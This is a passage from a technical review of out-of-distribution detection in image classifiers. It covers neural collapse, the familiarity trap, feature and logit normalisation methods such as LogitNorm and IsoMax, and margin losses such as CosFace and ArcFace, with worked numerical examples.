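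The paper also proves a general result that detection scores fail in such networks. The proof splits each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace (the few directions that carry most of the variation between classes) and a part outside it. Let ε measure how much the known and OOD features differ inside the subspace, and let τ² be an upper bound on the average squared length of the part outside. Then the distributions of nearest-neighbour distances for known and OOD inputs differ by at most ε + 4τ². A similar result covers softmax confidence and the energy score.

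An example shows why this does not prove that detection fails. Suppose every known test input lands exactly on a training point, while every OOD input matches a training point inside the subspace but lies 0.1 away from it outside. Known inputs then have a nearest-neighbour distance of 0 and OOD inputs a distance of 0.1. This difference is small, but the distance ranks every OOD input correctly and has an AUROC of 100%. (It also exceeds the stated limit, which is 0.04 here. The term 4τ² comes from a result about squared distances, and ordinary distances can differ by an amount proportional to τ.)

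The measurements suggest that the real networks resemble this example to some extent. On the six strongly collapsed datasets, OOD features had a larger component outside the class subspace than known features did in 28 of 30 random splits. Collapse had weakened the signal without destroying it. Distance-based scores could therefore recover part of it, as the AUROC figures show, averaged over the eight datasets:

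| Network and score | Images from another domain | Held-out classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax confidence | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher guidance, Mahalanobis distance | 95.6% | 77.6% |
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 62.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from each class's training features, giving more weight to differences in directions where those features vary little. For images from another domain, such as a street scene given to a tissue classifier, switching to this distance raised AUROC by 10 points on the same features, so at least 10 points of the loss came from apparent overlap. The switch did not improve AUROC for held-out classes.

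DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on varied images without labels, almost always detected a change of domain but did poorly on held-out classes. Its features captured the general look of an image better than fine differences, such as those between two kinds of tissue.

Fine-tuning on the eight datasets removed much of this advantage. DINOv2's AUROC for images from another domain dropped from 99.6% to 91.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores of Pearce and colleagues' fine-tuned networks, some of which were also trained on satellite and tissue images. The two papers used different OOD datasets and different fine-tuning, so we can't tell which difference matters. But starting from a pretrained network isn't enough by itself to ensure near-perfect OOD detection.

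As a remedy, Yang and colleagues use a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher during training. They remove the part of its features that separates the classes, and train the ResNet-50 to predict what is left while it also learns to classify. The teacher isn't needed after training. The method improved detection of both kinds of OOD input, but AUROC on held-out classes is still low, at 77.6%. The researchers attribute the low score to overlap from the shared camera and style, and regard the problem as largely unsolved.

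### The familiarity trap

Held-out classes are hardest to detect when they closely resemble a training class. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* for cases where a network confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it was trained on. Their example is a poisonous mushroom, missing from the training data, that looks like an edible one.

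To vary the resemblance, they used the biological classification of species in iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one set of ResNet-50 networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, and tested them on unknown species at seven levels of relatedness to the training species. The closest shared a genus with a training species, and the most distant were plants and fungi. All the networks started from random weights, so there was no pretraining that could have included the unknown species.

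For unknown species from a familiar genus, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection generally improved as the unknown species became less closely related, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than unrelated animals. The researchers suggest that this is because many of the bird and insect photographs had plants in the background. An unknown input can therefore resemble the training data because of content that wasn't labeled.

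For the closest species, distance in feature space did worse than the maximum logit, although it should have helped if those species overlapped only in their logits. With ensembles of five networks, the distance to the nearest training image had an AUROC of 64.1% for birds and 72.6% for insects, compared with 70.1% and 78.0% for the maximum logit. The distance used feature vectors rescaled to the same length, but keeping their original lengths lowered the AUROC further for the closest species.

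This suggests that many of the unknown birds lie among the known ones, but it does not prove true overlap. A nearest-neighbour distance weights every direction equally, so if two similar species differ only in a few small features, ordinary variation in pose and lighting could hide that difference. An oracle test on the same features would help settle whether the classes truly overlap.

Networks trained to name the species also detected unknown birds better than those trained to name only the genus, family or order, even when the unknown bird came from an unfamiliar order. The researchers think better accuracy on the known classes may explain this. Yang and colleagues' linear model suggests a related reason, that a network must keep more features to distinguish 745 species than a few dozen groups.

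Lang and colleagues then tried to push similar species apart. They trained networks to recognise species while making it hard to predict the genus, family or order from z, so that the networks would rely less on features that related species share. This raised the AUROC of single networks on the closest unknown species from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects, but detection of more distant species got worse.

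The opposite treatment, training networks to predict the genus, family and order along with the species, worked almost as well, reaching 69.3% for birds and 76.6% for insects. Compared with ordinary training, the first method moved the average position of an unknown bird species in feature space away from its closest known relatives, while the second moved it closer. The distance between species averages is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will mistake an unknown species for a known relative.

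## Normalising features or logits

A long feature vector can get high softmax confidence even when its direction is a mediocre match for every class. One proposed remedy is to take length out of the calculation. A cosine logit does this by dividing the dot product by both lengths:

ℓᵢ = s · (wᵢ·z) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖) = s cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between z and the class weight vector wᵢ, and s is a scale factor.

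The scale is necessary because a cosine can't exceed 1. With ten evenly spread classes and s = 1, a feature vector pointing exactly along its class's weight vector gets only 25.2% confidence, so the training loss stays high even for perfect features. Increasing s to about 6 raises the maximum confidence to 99%.

With a fixed scale, only the direction of z matters, so every feature vector can be treated as a point on a sphere, and the ordinary classifier's unbounded cones become patches on it. Moving outward along a ray in feature space no longer raises confidence, because every point on the ray has the same cosines. Confidence also no longer approaches 100% for the scaled-up inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. As the scaling increases, the direction of z generally converges, so the confidence does too.

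However, every direction on the sphere still falls in some class's patch. In the earlier example of three weight vectors 120 degrees apart, a cosine classifier with scale s gives every feature vector the confidence that the ordinary classifier gives a vector in the same direction with norm s. At s = 20, 94% of directions therefore get at least 90% confidence. Real feature spaces are less extreme, because much of a vector's length can lie in directions that softmax ignores.

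Normalising also raises the confidence of short vectors. Suppose a blurry teapot activates the toy classifier's features at a tenth of the original strength, giving z = (0.15, 0.05). The ordinary classifier classifies it as a cat with 43.8% confidence. A cosine classifier with the same weight vectors and s = 5 gives it 99.5%, the same as the original teapot at (1.5, 0.5). The cat at (2, 1) gets 98.9%. The ordinary classifier was more confident about the cat than the teapot, but the cosine classifier reverses the order because the teapot's direction is closer to the cat axis and length no longer affects confidence.

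### A cosine classifier without a margin

Face-recognition systems used cosine logits before OOD researchers did, often with an added angular margin. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, left out the margin and had the network predict the scale s for each input. Their detector rejects an input if its largest cosine is below a cut-off.

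Using the cosine instead of the probability matters here because s can grow exponentially along a ray. It is the exponential of a linear function of z, after batch normalisation, which sets no upper limit after training. The softmax confidence would then approach 100% even faster than in an ordinary classifier, while the largest cosine stays the same.

The researchers also found that an extra layer, which face-recognition systems add so that features can point anywhere on the sphere, didn't help detection. Without it, the features come from ReLUs and can't be negative, so they cover only a tiny part of the sphere. The network therefore can't produce features in much of the space that the classifier divides among its classes.

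The cosine layer lowered the accuracy of a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, from 81.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.0% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest running a standard network for classification and the cosine network for detection if the difference matters.

### How LogitNorm changes training

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, normalised the logit vector instead of the features. They argued that once the correct class is ahead, training can always reduce the cross-entropy loss by lengthening the logit vector. For example, the toy classifier's cat has logits (4, 0, −4) and a loss of 0.018. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but cuts the loss to 0.0003. They also found that during training on CIFAR-10, the logits of OOD images grew along with those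 of the training classes.

LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its own length before computing the loss:

loss = −log [ exp(ℓ_y / (τ‖ℓ‖)) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / (τ‖ℓ‖)) ],

where y is the correct class and τ is a temperature. The vector that enters softmax always has length 1/τ, which is 25 at their CIFAR-10 setting of τ = 0.04. Doubling the logits no longer changes the loss, so training can lower it only by turning the vector towards the correct class.

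Like the cosine scale, τ limits how low the loss can go, and the loss can approach zero only if τ is small. For ten classes and τ = 1, Wei and colleagues prove that the loss is at least 0.80. The true minimum is 1.42. Their bound is lower because the proof lets every logit reach its extreme value at once, which is impossible when the logit vector has a fixed length.

### The division comes off at test time

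Wei and colleagues detect OOD inputs using the raw logits, without dividing them by their length. The deployed network is therefore an ordinary network with a linear final layer, and its confident regions are still unbounded. Their method changes only how far out the features of real images lie.

The average logit lengths show this for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images. The FPR95 column is an average over six OOD datasets. The last two columns give the highest softmax confidence possible for a ten-class logit vector of the average length.

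| Training loss | Logit length, known / OOD | FPR95 | Confidence limit, known | Confidence limit, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 / 10.91 | 49.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on logit length | 1.90 / 1.74 | 57.6% | 45% | 41% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 / 0.49 | 15.7% | 35% | 16% |

The penalty made all the logits short, and detection got worse. LogitNorm made the OOD logits much shorter than the known ones, which were 3.0 times as long instead of 1.2 times. So although LogitNorm was designed to remove the influence of length from training, the resulting detector relies heavily on length. Wei and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

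These gains were large for 2022. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose from 91.6% to 96.9%, and FPR95 on SVHN fell from 50.3% to 8.0%. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, but FPR95 on photographs of scenes barely changed (81.1% to 80.2%). All six OOD datasets contained textures, house numbers or scenes, so the experiments didn't test new classes of object.

The network has low confidence on known images as well as OOD ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 94.7% accurate, but its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 67 points, which implies an average confidence of about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced that error to 0.4 points, slightly better than for cross-entropy, but it also raises confidence on OOD images. With an illustrative temperature of 0.2, the limits in the last row rise to 99.6% for known images and 60% for OOD ones. An engineer who wants usable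 probabilities therefore has to accept higher confidence on OOD images, although the difference in length remains.

In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to the feature vector. They fix its length during training and when choosing the class, but not when scoring an input for OOD detection. They argue that the network learns to place the features of known images near the surface of a sphere, while OOD images lack the features needed to reach it. Rescaling every feature vector to the surface before scoring would hide this difference. With softmax confidence as the score, T2FNorm's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 averaged 21.0% over three architectures, compared with 22.9% for LogitNorm and 51.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 65.1%, 67.6% and 79.4%.

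### Where LogitNorm falls short

Later tests on larger benchmarks separated near from far OOD images, and the results were weaker for the near ones. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained ResNet-18 networks on the three smaller datasets below and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ELogitNorm is their own variant of logit normalisation. The figures are AUROCs for softmax confidence.

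| Training set | OOD images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
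| ImageNet | Far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on every dataset but made near-OOD detection worse on all except CIFAR-10. We would expect this if its advantage comes from length, since an image that resembles a known class activates many of that class's features and so gets a longer vector. The ImageNet average combines a fall in AUROC from 72.1% to 67.5% on SSB-hard, a test set of similar classes, with a rise from 80.0% to 81.7% on NINCO.

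Ding and colleagues trace the weakness to two kinds of collapse. First, LogitNorm's features vary along fewer directions than an ordinary network's, which leaves less information for separating similar inputs. Second, they show that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of z, so LogitNorm in effect scales each example by its distance from the origin. They argue that this draws features towards the origin.

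ELogitNorm divides the logits by the average distance from z to the boundaries of the predicted class:

D(z) = average over the other classes i of (ℓ_max − ℓᵢ) / ‖w_max − wᵢ‖,

where ℓ_max is the largest logit and w_max its class weight vector. This distance is zero wherever all the classes tie. With 512 features and ten classes, that is a space of 503 dimensions instead of one point, so features have more room to vary.

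If we ignore biases, doubling z doubles both the logits and D(z), so lengthening the features doesn't lower this loss either. Doubling the weight vectors doubles the logits but leaves D(z) unchanged, so the weights can learn the scale that τ sets in LogitNorm. This helps explain why ELogitNorm needs no temperature.

A network is best calibrated when its logits are divided the same way as in training. On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm's calibration error was 1.8 points with the division by D(z) and 26.7 without it. LogitNorm's was 4.1 points with its own division and 58.7 without. Cross-entropy had a lower error than ELogitNorm with raw logits (3.3), and LogitNorm's was slightly lower than ELogitNorm's when both used LogitNorm's division. These results, from the researchers' own table, contradict their description of ELogitNorm as the best calibrated under every scaling.

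Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, makes a different criticism, arguing that LogitNorm interferes with neural collapse. With softmax confidence as the score, training an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs instead of 100 raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 81.7%, while LogitNorm's stayed at 78.6%. Abrahao describes this as degradation with longer training, though LogitNorm's AUROC did not fall. With the energy score, LogitNorm reached 74.5% after 400 epochs, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training.

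On ImageNet-200, LogitNorm's AUROC with the energy score was 29.7%, far worse than chance. The temperature of the score may be part of the reason. In an illustrative ten-class case, a known image and an OOD image have logit vectors of length 1.48 and 0.49, each with one high logit and nine equal, lower ones. Their largest logits are 1.40 and 0.46, but their energy scores are 2.47 and 2.32, because the nine lower logits contribute most of the sum of exponentials in the score. Adding 0.2 to all the OOD image's logits would raise its energy score to 2.52 and reverse the order. Wei and colleagues avoided this by computing the energy score at a temperature of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, which makes it nearly equal to the largest logit. Abrahao's definition has no such adjustment.

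Small differences between these papers' results should also be interpreted cautiously. For near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, both report 88.0% for ordinary training, but Abrahao measured 89.7% for LogitNorm, while Ding and colleagues measured 92.3%.

### IsoMax: distances instead of dot products

IsoMax, the loss that *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes, gives each class a learned point in feature space, called a prototype, and uses the negative distance to it as the logit:

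ℓᵢ = −E ‖z − pᵢ‖,

where pᵢ is the prototype of class i. The constant E is 10 during training, which lets the loss approach zero, and 1 at test time.

Using distances as logits limits confidence. By the triangle inequality, the difference between z's distances to two prototypes can't exceed the distance between the prototypes. If two prototypes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), this difference is at most 2 and the confidence at most 88%. But z = (1, 0), which lies on a prototype, and z = (1000, 0), which is 999 units away from it, both reach that maximum. Softmax uses only the differences between distances, as it does with dot products, so the region of maximum confidence is still unbounded.

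The smallest distance itself would separate these two points. *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (Macêdo and Ludermir, 2021) later changed how the loss computes distances, switched to a score of this kind, and reported significantly better detection.

The original IsoMax uses an entropy score, which measures how unevenly the probabilities are spread over all the classes. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, AUROC rose from 86.6% to 96.6%. Most of this gain came from training, since IsoMax with ordinary softmax confidence reached 94.6%, while an ordinary network with the entropy score reached only 86.9%. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the standard network in all six combinations of architecture and training set. The practical gain could still be small. On CIFAR-100 with SVHN, AUROC rose from 80.1% to 88.6%, but the share of OOD images rejected when 95% of in-distribution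 images were accepted rose only from 20.6% to 23.4%.

### Hyperspherical confidence mapping

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, use a unit sphere without forcing predictions onto it. Their network predicts a magnitude R and a direction vector d, and trains by regression so that R times d matches the correct answer. For classification, the answer is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so both R and the length of d should be 1. The uncertainty score is

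u = R × | ‖d‖ − 1 |.

Suppose an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Training with squared error pushes the output towards the average of the two answers, (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. With R = 1, the uncertainty is 0.29. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, the uncertain points lay near the decision boundary.

The score therefore detects ambiguity between known classes, as softmax confidence does. An OOD image whose predicted direction is exactly (1, 0) gets an uncertainty score of zero. Choi and colleagues prove that a high score implies a large prediction error when the error in R is small. But a large error doesn't imply a high score, since a dog predicted as exactly "cat" also scores zero.

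Far from the training data, the score may behave better than softmax. If an ordinary linear layer produces d, then the length of d grows along most rays and moves away from 1, so u increases as long as R doesn't shrink to compensate. But moving z any distance in a direction that affects neither output leaves u unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, the method needed to be combined with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and so trains the network to predict shorter directions. With mixup, its average AUROC was 89.4%, compared with 91.0% for a nearest-neighbour distance and 90.4% for a detector called NCI. Yang and colleagues describe NCI as combining a feature-norm term with the alignment between z and the predicted class's weight vector.

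### When the norm is worth keeping

As the PostMax example showed, dividing by the feature norm helps detection if OOD features are longer than known ones, but removes useful information if they are shorter.

In small convolutional networks trained from scratch, the information that normalising removes usually matters more. Abrahao measured the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 relative to their overall average. Near-OOD features were 84% as long as those of training images, and far-OOD features 76%. The average largest cosine was 0.96 for training images, 0.72 for near-OOD images and 0.70 for far-OOD ones. A logit multiplies length by cosine, and on a logarithmic scale length accounts for 38% of the gap in that product for near-OOD images and 46% for far-OOD ones. Using training images as the known examples probably exaggerates the cosine gap. But a cosine classifier divides out lengths measured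 from the origin, and by that measure OOD features were only 5% shorter.

Training with cosines can more than make up for ignoring length in the detection score. Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with Generalized ODIN, which trains a cosine-based classifier and detects OOD inputs by their largest cosine, a score that ignores length. On the same CIFAR-10 architecture, Generalized ODIN had an FPR95 of 25.2%, about half that of cross-entropy. LogitNorm, which keeps length in the score, had 15.7%. The methods differ in other ways too, but these results suggest that, for networks like these, it is better to normalise during training and keep the norm in the detection score.

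A 2022 study by Haas and colleagues also supports normalising features during training, but later papers disagree about why it helps. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that normalisation makes neural collapse happen earlier and improves OOD detection. Yang and colleagues report that representations close to neural collapse harm OOD detection and that normalisation partly offsets the harm.

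The opposite approach is to increase the difference in norm. *BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial OOD features during training and sorts them onto shells closer to the centre than the known features. Abrahao's GEODE also trains artificial OOD features to have small norms. It didn't improve on ordinary training for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, and Abrahao attributes this to the layer normalisation before the classifier, which erases the differences in norm. The transformer also failed to reach neural collapse on such a small dataset, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But in networks with this design, dividing features by their norm has little effect.

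Overconfidence caused by vector length is the bigger problem in large pretrained networks where unknown images have longer vectors than known ones, as Cruz and colleagues reported. In those networks, dividing by the norm should help even without retraining.

Park and colleagues offer a way to choose how much of the norm to remove when a network's behaviour is unknown. They create artificial OOD examples by masking the logits of known images, then pick the exponent α in z/‖z‖ᵅ that best separates these examples from the known images. This needs no real OOD data, but the chosen α will suit real OOD inputs only if their feature norms differ from those of known images in much the same way as the artificial examples' norms do.

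## How margin losses work in training and what remains at test time

A cosine classifier still assigns every direction to one of the classes it was trained on. Margin losses are meant to cluster each class's features more tightly. They lower the correct class's score during training, so that it has to win by a set amount before the loss becomes small. Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, call two of these losses, CosFace and ArcFace, the de facto standard in face and speaker recognition.

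### Four ways to handicap the correct class

The earliest of the four main versions is L-Softmax, from Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*. It multiplies the angle θ between z and the correct class's weight vector by a whole number m, which lowers that class's logit, and leaves the other logits alone. With two classes and weight vectors of equal length, an example of class 1 then needs mθ₁ < θ₂ instead of θ₁ < θ₂. Because cos(mθ) starts to rise again once mθ passes 180 degrees, the loss uses a function that keeps falling:

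ψ(θ) = (−1)ᵏ cos(mθ) − 2k, for θ between kπ/m and (k + 1)π/m.

*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) kept this function but fixed the length of every class weight vector at 1 and removed the biases. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) also fixed the length of z, and subtracted the margin from the cosine instead of multiplying the angle. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) added the margin to the angle.

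| Loss | Correct class's logit in training | Typical settings |
|---|---|---|
| L-Softmax | ‖w‖ ‖z‖ ψ(θ) | m = 2 to 4 |
| SphereFace | ‖z‖ ψ(θ) | m = 4 |
| CosFace | s (cos θ − m) | m = 0.35, s = 64 |
| ArcFace | s cos(θ + m) | m = 0.5 radians (28.6°), s = 64 |

The losses confine a class's feature vectors to regions of different shapes. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The next table gives the largest angle between a feature vector and its own class's weight vector that satisfies each training requirement. The angle depends on whether the feature vector leans towards the other class's weight vector, directly away from it, or out of the plane that contains both weight vectors.

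| Training requirement | Towards the rival | Out of the plane | Away from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 45° | 90° | 135° |
| L-Softmax or SphereFace, m = 4 | 18° | 22.5° | 30° |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 30.7° | 69.5° | 120.7° |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 30.7° | 61.4° | 120.7° |

CosFace and ArcFace both open a gap of about 29 degrees between the two classes, but they hardly limit each class on the side facing away from the other. SphereFace limits each class on every side. It was designed to make any two images of one class closer together than any two images of different classes, and the SphereFace paper proves that with two classes this requires an m of at least 2 + √3, or about 3.7. At m = 4, each class in the example spans 48 degrees of the plane (18 + 30), which is less than the 54-degree gap between them.

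SphereFace training was unstable at this setting, so the team mixed in the ordinary softmax loss, which Deng and colleagues say dominated training. When Deng and colleagues reimplemented SphereFace without the mixture, it worked best at m = 1.35. With that margin, the gap in the example is only 13 degrees.

In SphereFace and CosFace, the size of the gap also depends on the angle between the weight vectors. SphereFace's gap shrinks in proportion to that angle, so similar classes get the least separation, which the CosFace paper treats as a flaw. CosFace's gap grows as the angle shrinks, reaching 41 degrees when the weight vectors are 60 degrees apart. ArcFace's gap is always 28.6 degrees.

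### One ArcFace training step

In the same two-class example, suppose a training image's feature vector lies between the two weight vectors, 40 degrees from its own class's and 50 degrees from the rival's. One ArcFace step at scale 64 goes as follows:

1. Without a margin, the logits would be 64 cos 40° = 49.0 and 64 cos 50° = 41.1. The correct class would have a probability of 99.96%, and the loss would be 0.0004.
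2. ArcFace adds 28.6 degrees to the correct class's angle, which lowers its logit to 64 cos 68.6° = 23.3. The rival's logit stays at 41.1.
3. The correct class is now 17.8 behind. Its probability is about 2 in 100 million, and the loss is 17.8.
4. The loss rises with the angle at a rate of 64 (sin 68.6° + sin 50°) = 109 per radian. Without the margin, the rate would be 0.034, so the margin makes the pull towards the class about 3,200 times as strong.
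5. With a step size of 0.001, the feature vector moves 6.2 degrees closer to its class's weight vector, and the loss falls to 6.0.

A second step brings the angle to 27.5 degrees, inside the 30.7-degree limit, and the loss drops to 0.002. Real training can't move a feature vector directly. It changes the network and the class weight vectors, which all the examples share, so progress is slower. But the margin has the same effect, because an image that would already have a small loss under an ordinary cosine classifier continues to produce a large loss until its feature vector is much closer to its class weight vector.

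Face recognition uses thousands of classes, one for each person. Zheng (2025), in *ExpFace*, gives a simple form of the loss for the case where z is at the same angle b from every other class's weight vector:

loss = log(1 + exp(s cos b − s cos(θ + m) + log(K − 1))),

where K is the number of classes. Angles to the wrong classes stay near 90 degrees in training. CASIA-WebFace, a common training set, has 10,575 people. With that many classes and b = 90°, the correct class reaches a probability of 50% at 81.7 degrees from its weight vector without a margin, and at 53.0 degrees with ArcFace's. When the rivals are all at right angles to z, the margin therefore reduces the allowed angle by its full 28.6 degrees.

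### The isolation argument

You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVFace*, describe the weakness that margins are meant to fix. Ordinary softmax training leaves the features of each person scattered, and the resulting classifier tends to assign unknown faces to people it knows. It is tempting to conclude that margins will isolate the known classes from OOD inputs. That conclusion requires four premises:

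1. Margins make classes compact.
2. Compact classes leave empty space between them.
3. OOD inputs fall in that space.
4. The detector rejects that space.

Deng and colleagues measured compactness and separation in ResNet-50 networks trained on CASIA-WebFace, comparing ArcFace with a cosine classifier that had no margin. Their test set, LFW, contained only people absent from training. A person's centre is the average position of that person's features.

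| Average angle | No margin | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Training image to its person's centre | 50.5° | 38.5° |
| Training person's centre to the nearest other centre | 59.2° | 65.8° |
| Class weight vector to that class's centre | 44.3° | 14.3° |
| New person's image to that person's centre | 34.0° | 28.1° |
| New person's centre to the nearest other centre | 65.6° | 66.6° |

The margin made classes more compact, but the effect was half as large for people the network had never seen. It moved the centres of their classes only one degree further apart.

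Making each class compact isn't enough on its own. Deng and colleagues also tried a loss that penalised the angle between an image and its class's weight vector. This shrank the average angle between training images and their centres to 17.5 degrees, but the nearest centres were then only 24.1 degrees apart. ArcFace was more accurate on all three face-verification tests.

### The space was already empty

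If we draw a circle around each training person's centre with the average ArcFace radius of 38.5 degrees, neighbouring circles overlap, because the two radii add up to 77 degrees and the centres are only 65.8 degrees apart. This differs from the usual diagrams of margin losses, which show two-dimensional features from a handful of people with clear gaps between the classes. For new people, the circles are separated by about 10 degrees, whereas without a margin they overlap by about 2 degrees.

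However, most of a 512-dimensional sphere is empty with or without a margin. Even if each of the 10,575 classes filled every direction within 70 degrees of its centre, much farther out than the average image in either network, together they would cover less than one part in 100 billion of the sphere. The premise that compact classes leave space between them is therefore true, but the margin creates almost none of that space. The margin changes how far known images are from their class's centre, which matters for OOD inputs that land nearby.

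### Where unfamiliar inputs land

The loss has no term for inputs from outside the training classes, so training does not push an unfamiliar input such as a teapot into the empty space between classes. The best reason to expect it there is indirect: almost all directions are far from every class, and deep networks tend to map unfamiliar images to unusual directions.

Zheng also observes that when a training set mislabels a stranger's face as one of its people, the face's features tend to end up far from every class centre, including that person's, even though the loss pulls them towards the wrong label. This suggests that a margin-trained network doesn't simply absorb every stranger into a known class. But the network was trained on these photographs, where they conflicted with correctly labelled ones, so their positions are weak evidence about where a new kind of input will land at test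 time.

Margin losses could also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. A network can tighten the cat class by discarding whatever varies between cats. If an unfamiliar animal differs from cats mainly in what the network discards, the network may give it nearly the same features as a cat, which is called feature collapse. The formulas for margin losses don't determine which effect is larger, so only experiments with unknown classes can show whether the losses help.

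### The margin disappears at test time

The margin can be applied only in training, because the code has to know the correct class and a new input has no label. Koutsianos and colleagues show that CosFace is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy training in which the correct class has its prior weight multiplied by exp(−sm). At the usual settings, the correct class starts with about one five-billionth of the weight of each other class. At test time, all the classes have equal weight again.

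After training, L-Softmax produces an ordinary linear layer, and SphereFace produces one with weight vectors of length 1. Both still have unbounded regions of feature space where confidence rises with the feature norm. CosFace and ArcFace produce a cosine classifier with logits 64 cos θ, the same formula as a cosine classifier trained without a margin.

Suppose two class centres (the class weight vectors) are 90 degrees apart, and a feature vector lies in their plane, δ degrees from the boundary between the classes. The winning logit leads by 64√2 sin δ. A confidence of 90% needs a lead of log 9, or 2.2, which the feature vector reaches just 1.4 degrees from the boundary. At 3 degrees, confidence is already 99.1%. ArcFace training keeps the two classes apart by a gap of 28.6 degrees, but confidence is below 90% only in the middle 2.8 degrees, so an OOD input that lands elsewhere in the gap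 gets a confident label.

Most directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to both centres, because the cosine between a random direction and a given centre averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The difference between the two cosines has a standard deviation of 1/16, so after multiplying by the scale of 64, one class's logit typically leads the other's by about 4. A lead above 2.2 gives over 90% confidence, and about 58% of random directions reach this although they resemble neither class.

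The scale causes this, not the margin. Wang and colleagues, the CosFace team, derived a lower limit on the scale needed for a given confidence P at a class centre:

s ≥ ((K − 1)/K) log((K − 1)P/(1 − P)).

For 99% confidence with 10,575 classes, the limit on the scale is 13.9. At that scale, only about 1% of random directions would get over 90% confidence in the two-centre example. The 58% figure also depends on having only two classes. With 10,575 centres in random directions and a scale of 64, the probability is spread across many classes with small logits, and by a rough estimate fewer than one random direction in a thousand gets over 90%.

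### What a cosine threshold adds

Suppose the detector instead accepts an input only if its cosine with a class centre is at least 0.2, so it lies within 78.5 degrees of the centre. This threshold is very loose, but a cosine of 0.2 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average for a random direction. With one centre, the detector therefore accepts only about 1 random direction in 400,000.

Softmax confidence depends on the difference between two cosines, while the threshold applies to a single cosine. For example, an input pointing exactly opposite the second centre is 90 degrees from the first, so it resembles neither class. Its logit for the first class is still 64 higher than for the second, which makes softmax confidence in the first class indistinguishable from 100%. The threshold rejects the input because its cosine with the first centre is zero.

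A classifier could apply the margin at test time by accepting an input only if its highest cosine exceeds the second highest by at least 0.35, the margin used in CosFace. With two centres, this rule accepts only about 1 in 75 million random directions. But the rule is itself a threshold, and it still accepts the direction opposite the second centre, where the difference is 1.

A cosine threshold has to rise as the number of classes grows. If 10,575 centres point in random directions, about 2.6% of other random directions have a cosine above the 0.2 threshold with at least one centre. Raising the threshold to 0.3 cuts this to about 2 in 100 million.

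None of these calculations assumes that the network was trained with a margin, so for random directions the threshold alone provides the isolation. The margin helps by allowing a stricter threshold. Deng and colleagues' angles imply that the average cosine between a training image and its class weight vector is about 0.46 without a margin and 0.76 with ArcFace. Much of the increase comes from the weight vector moving closer to the class's centre. A threshold of 0.6 would accept most known images in the ArcFace network but reject most of them in the network trained without a margin.

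Suppose an unfamiliar face has a cosine of 0.45 with the nearest class weight vector in both networks. The ArcFace network can reject it while rejecting few known images. In the network trained without the margin, a threshold that rejects it also rejects nearly half the known images. This benefit exists only if margin training doesn't raise the unfamiliar face's cosine by about as much as it raises the cosines of known images.

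### Real features are not random directions

Real unfamiliar inputs come much closer to known classes than random directions do, because they share features with those classes. All faces have eyes and a mouth, for example. If the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace had centres in random directions, each centre would typically be about 80 degrees from its nearest neighbour. With ArcFace, the average was 65.8 degrees.

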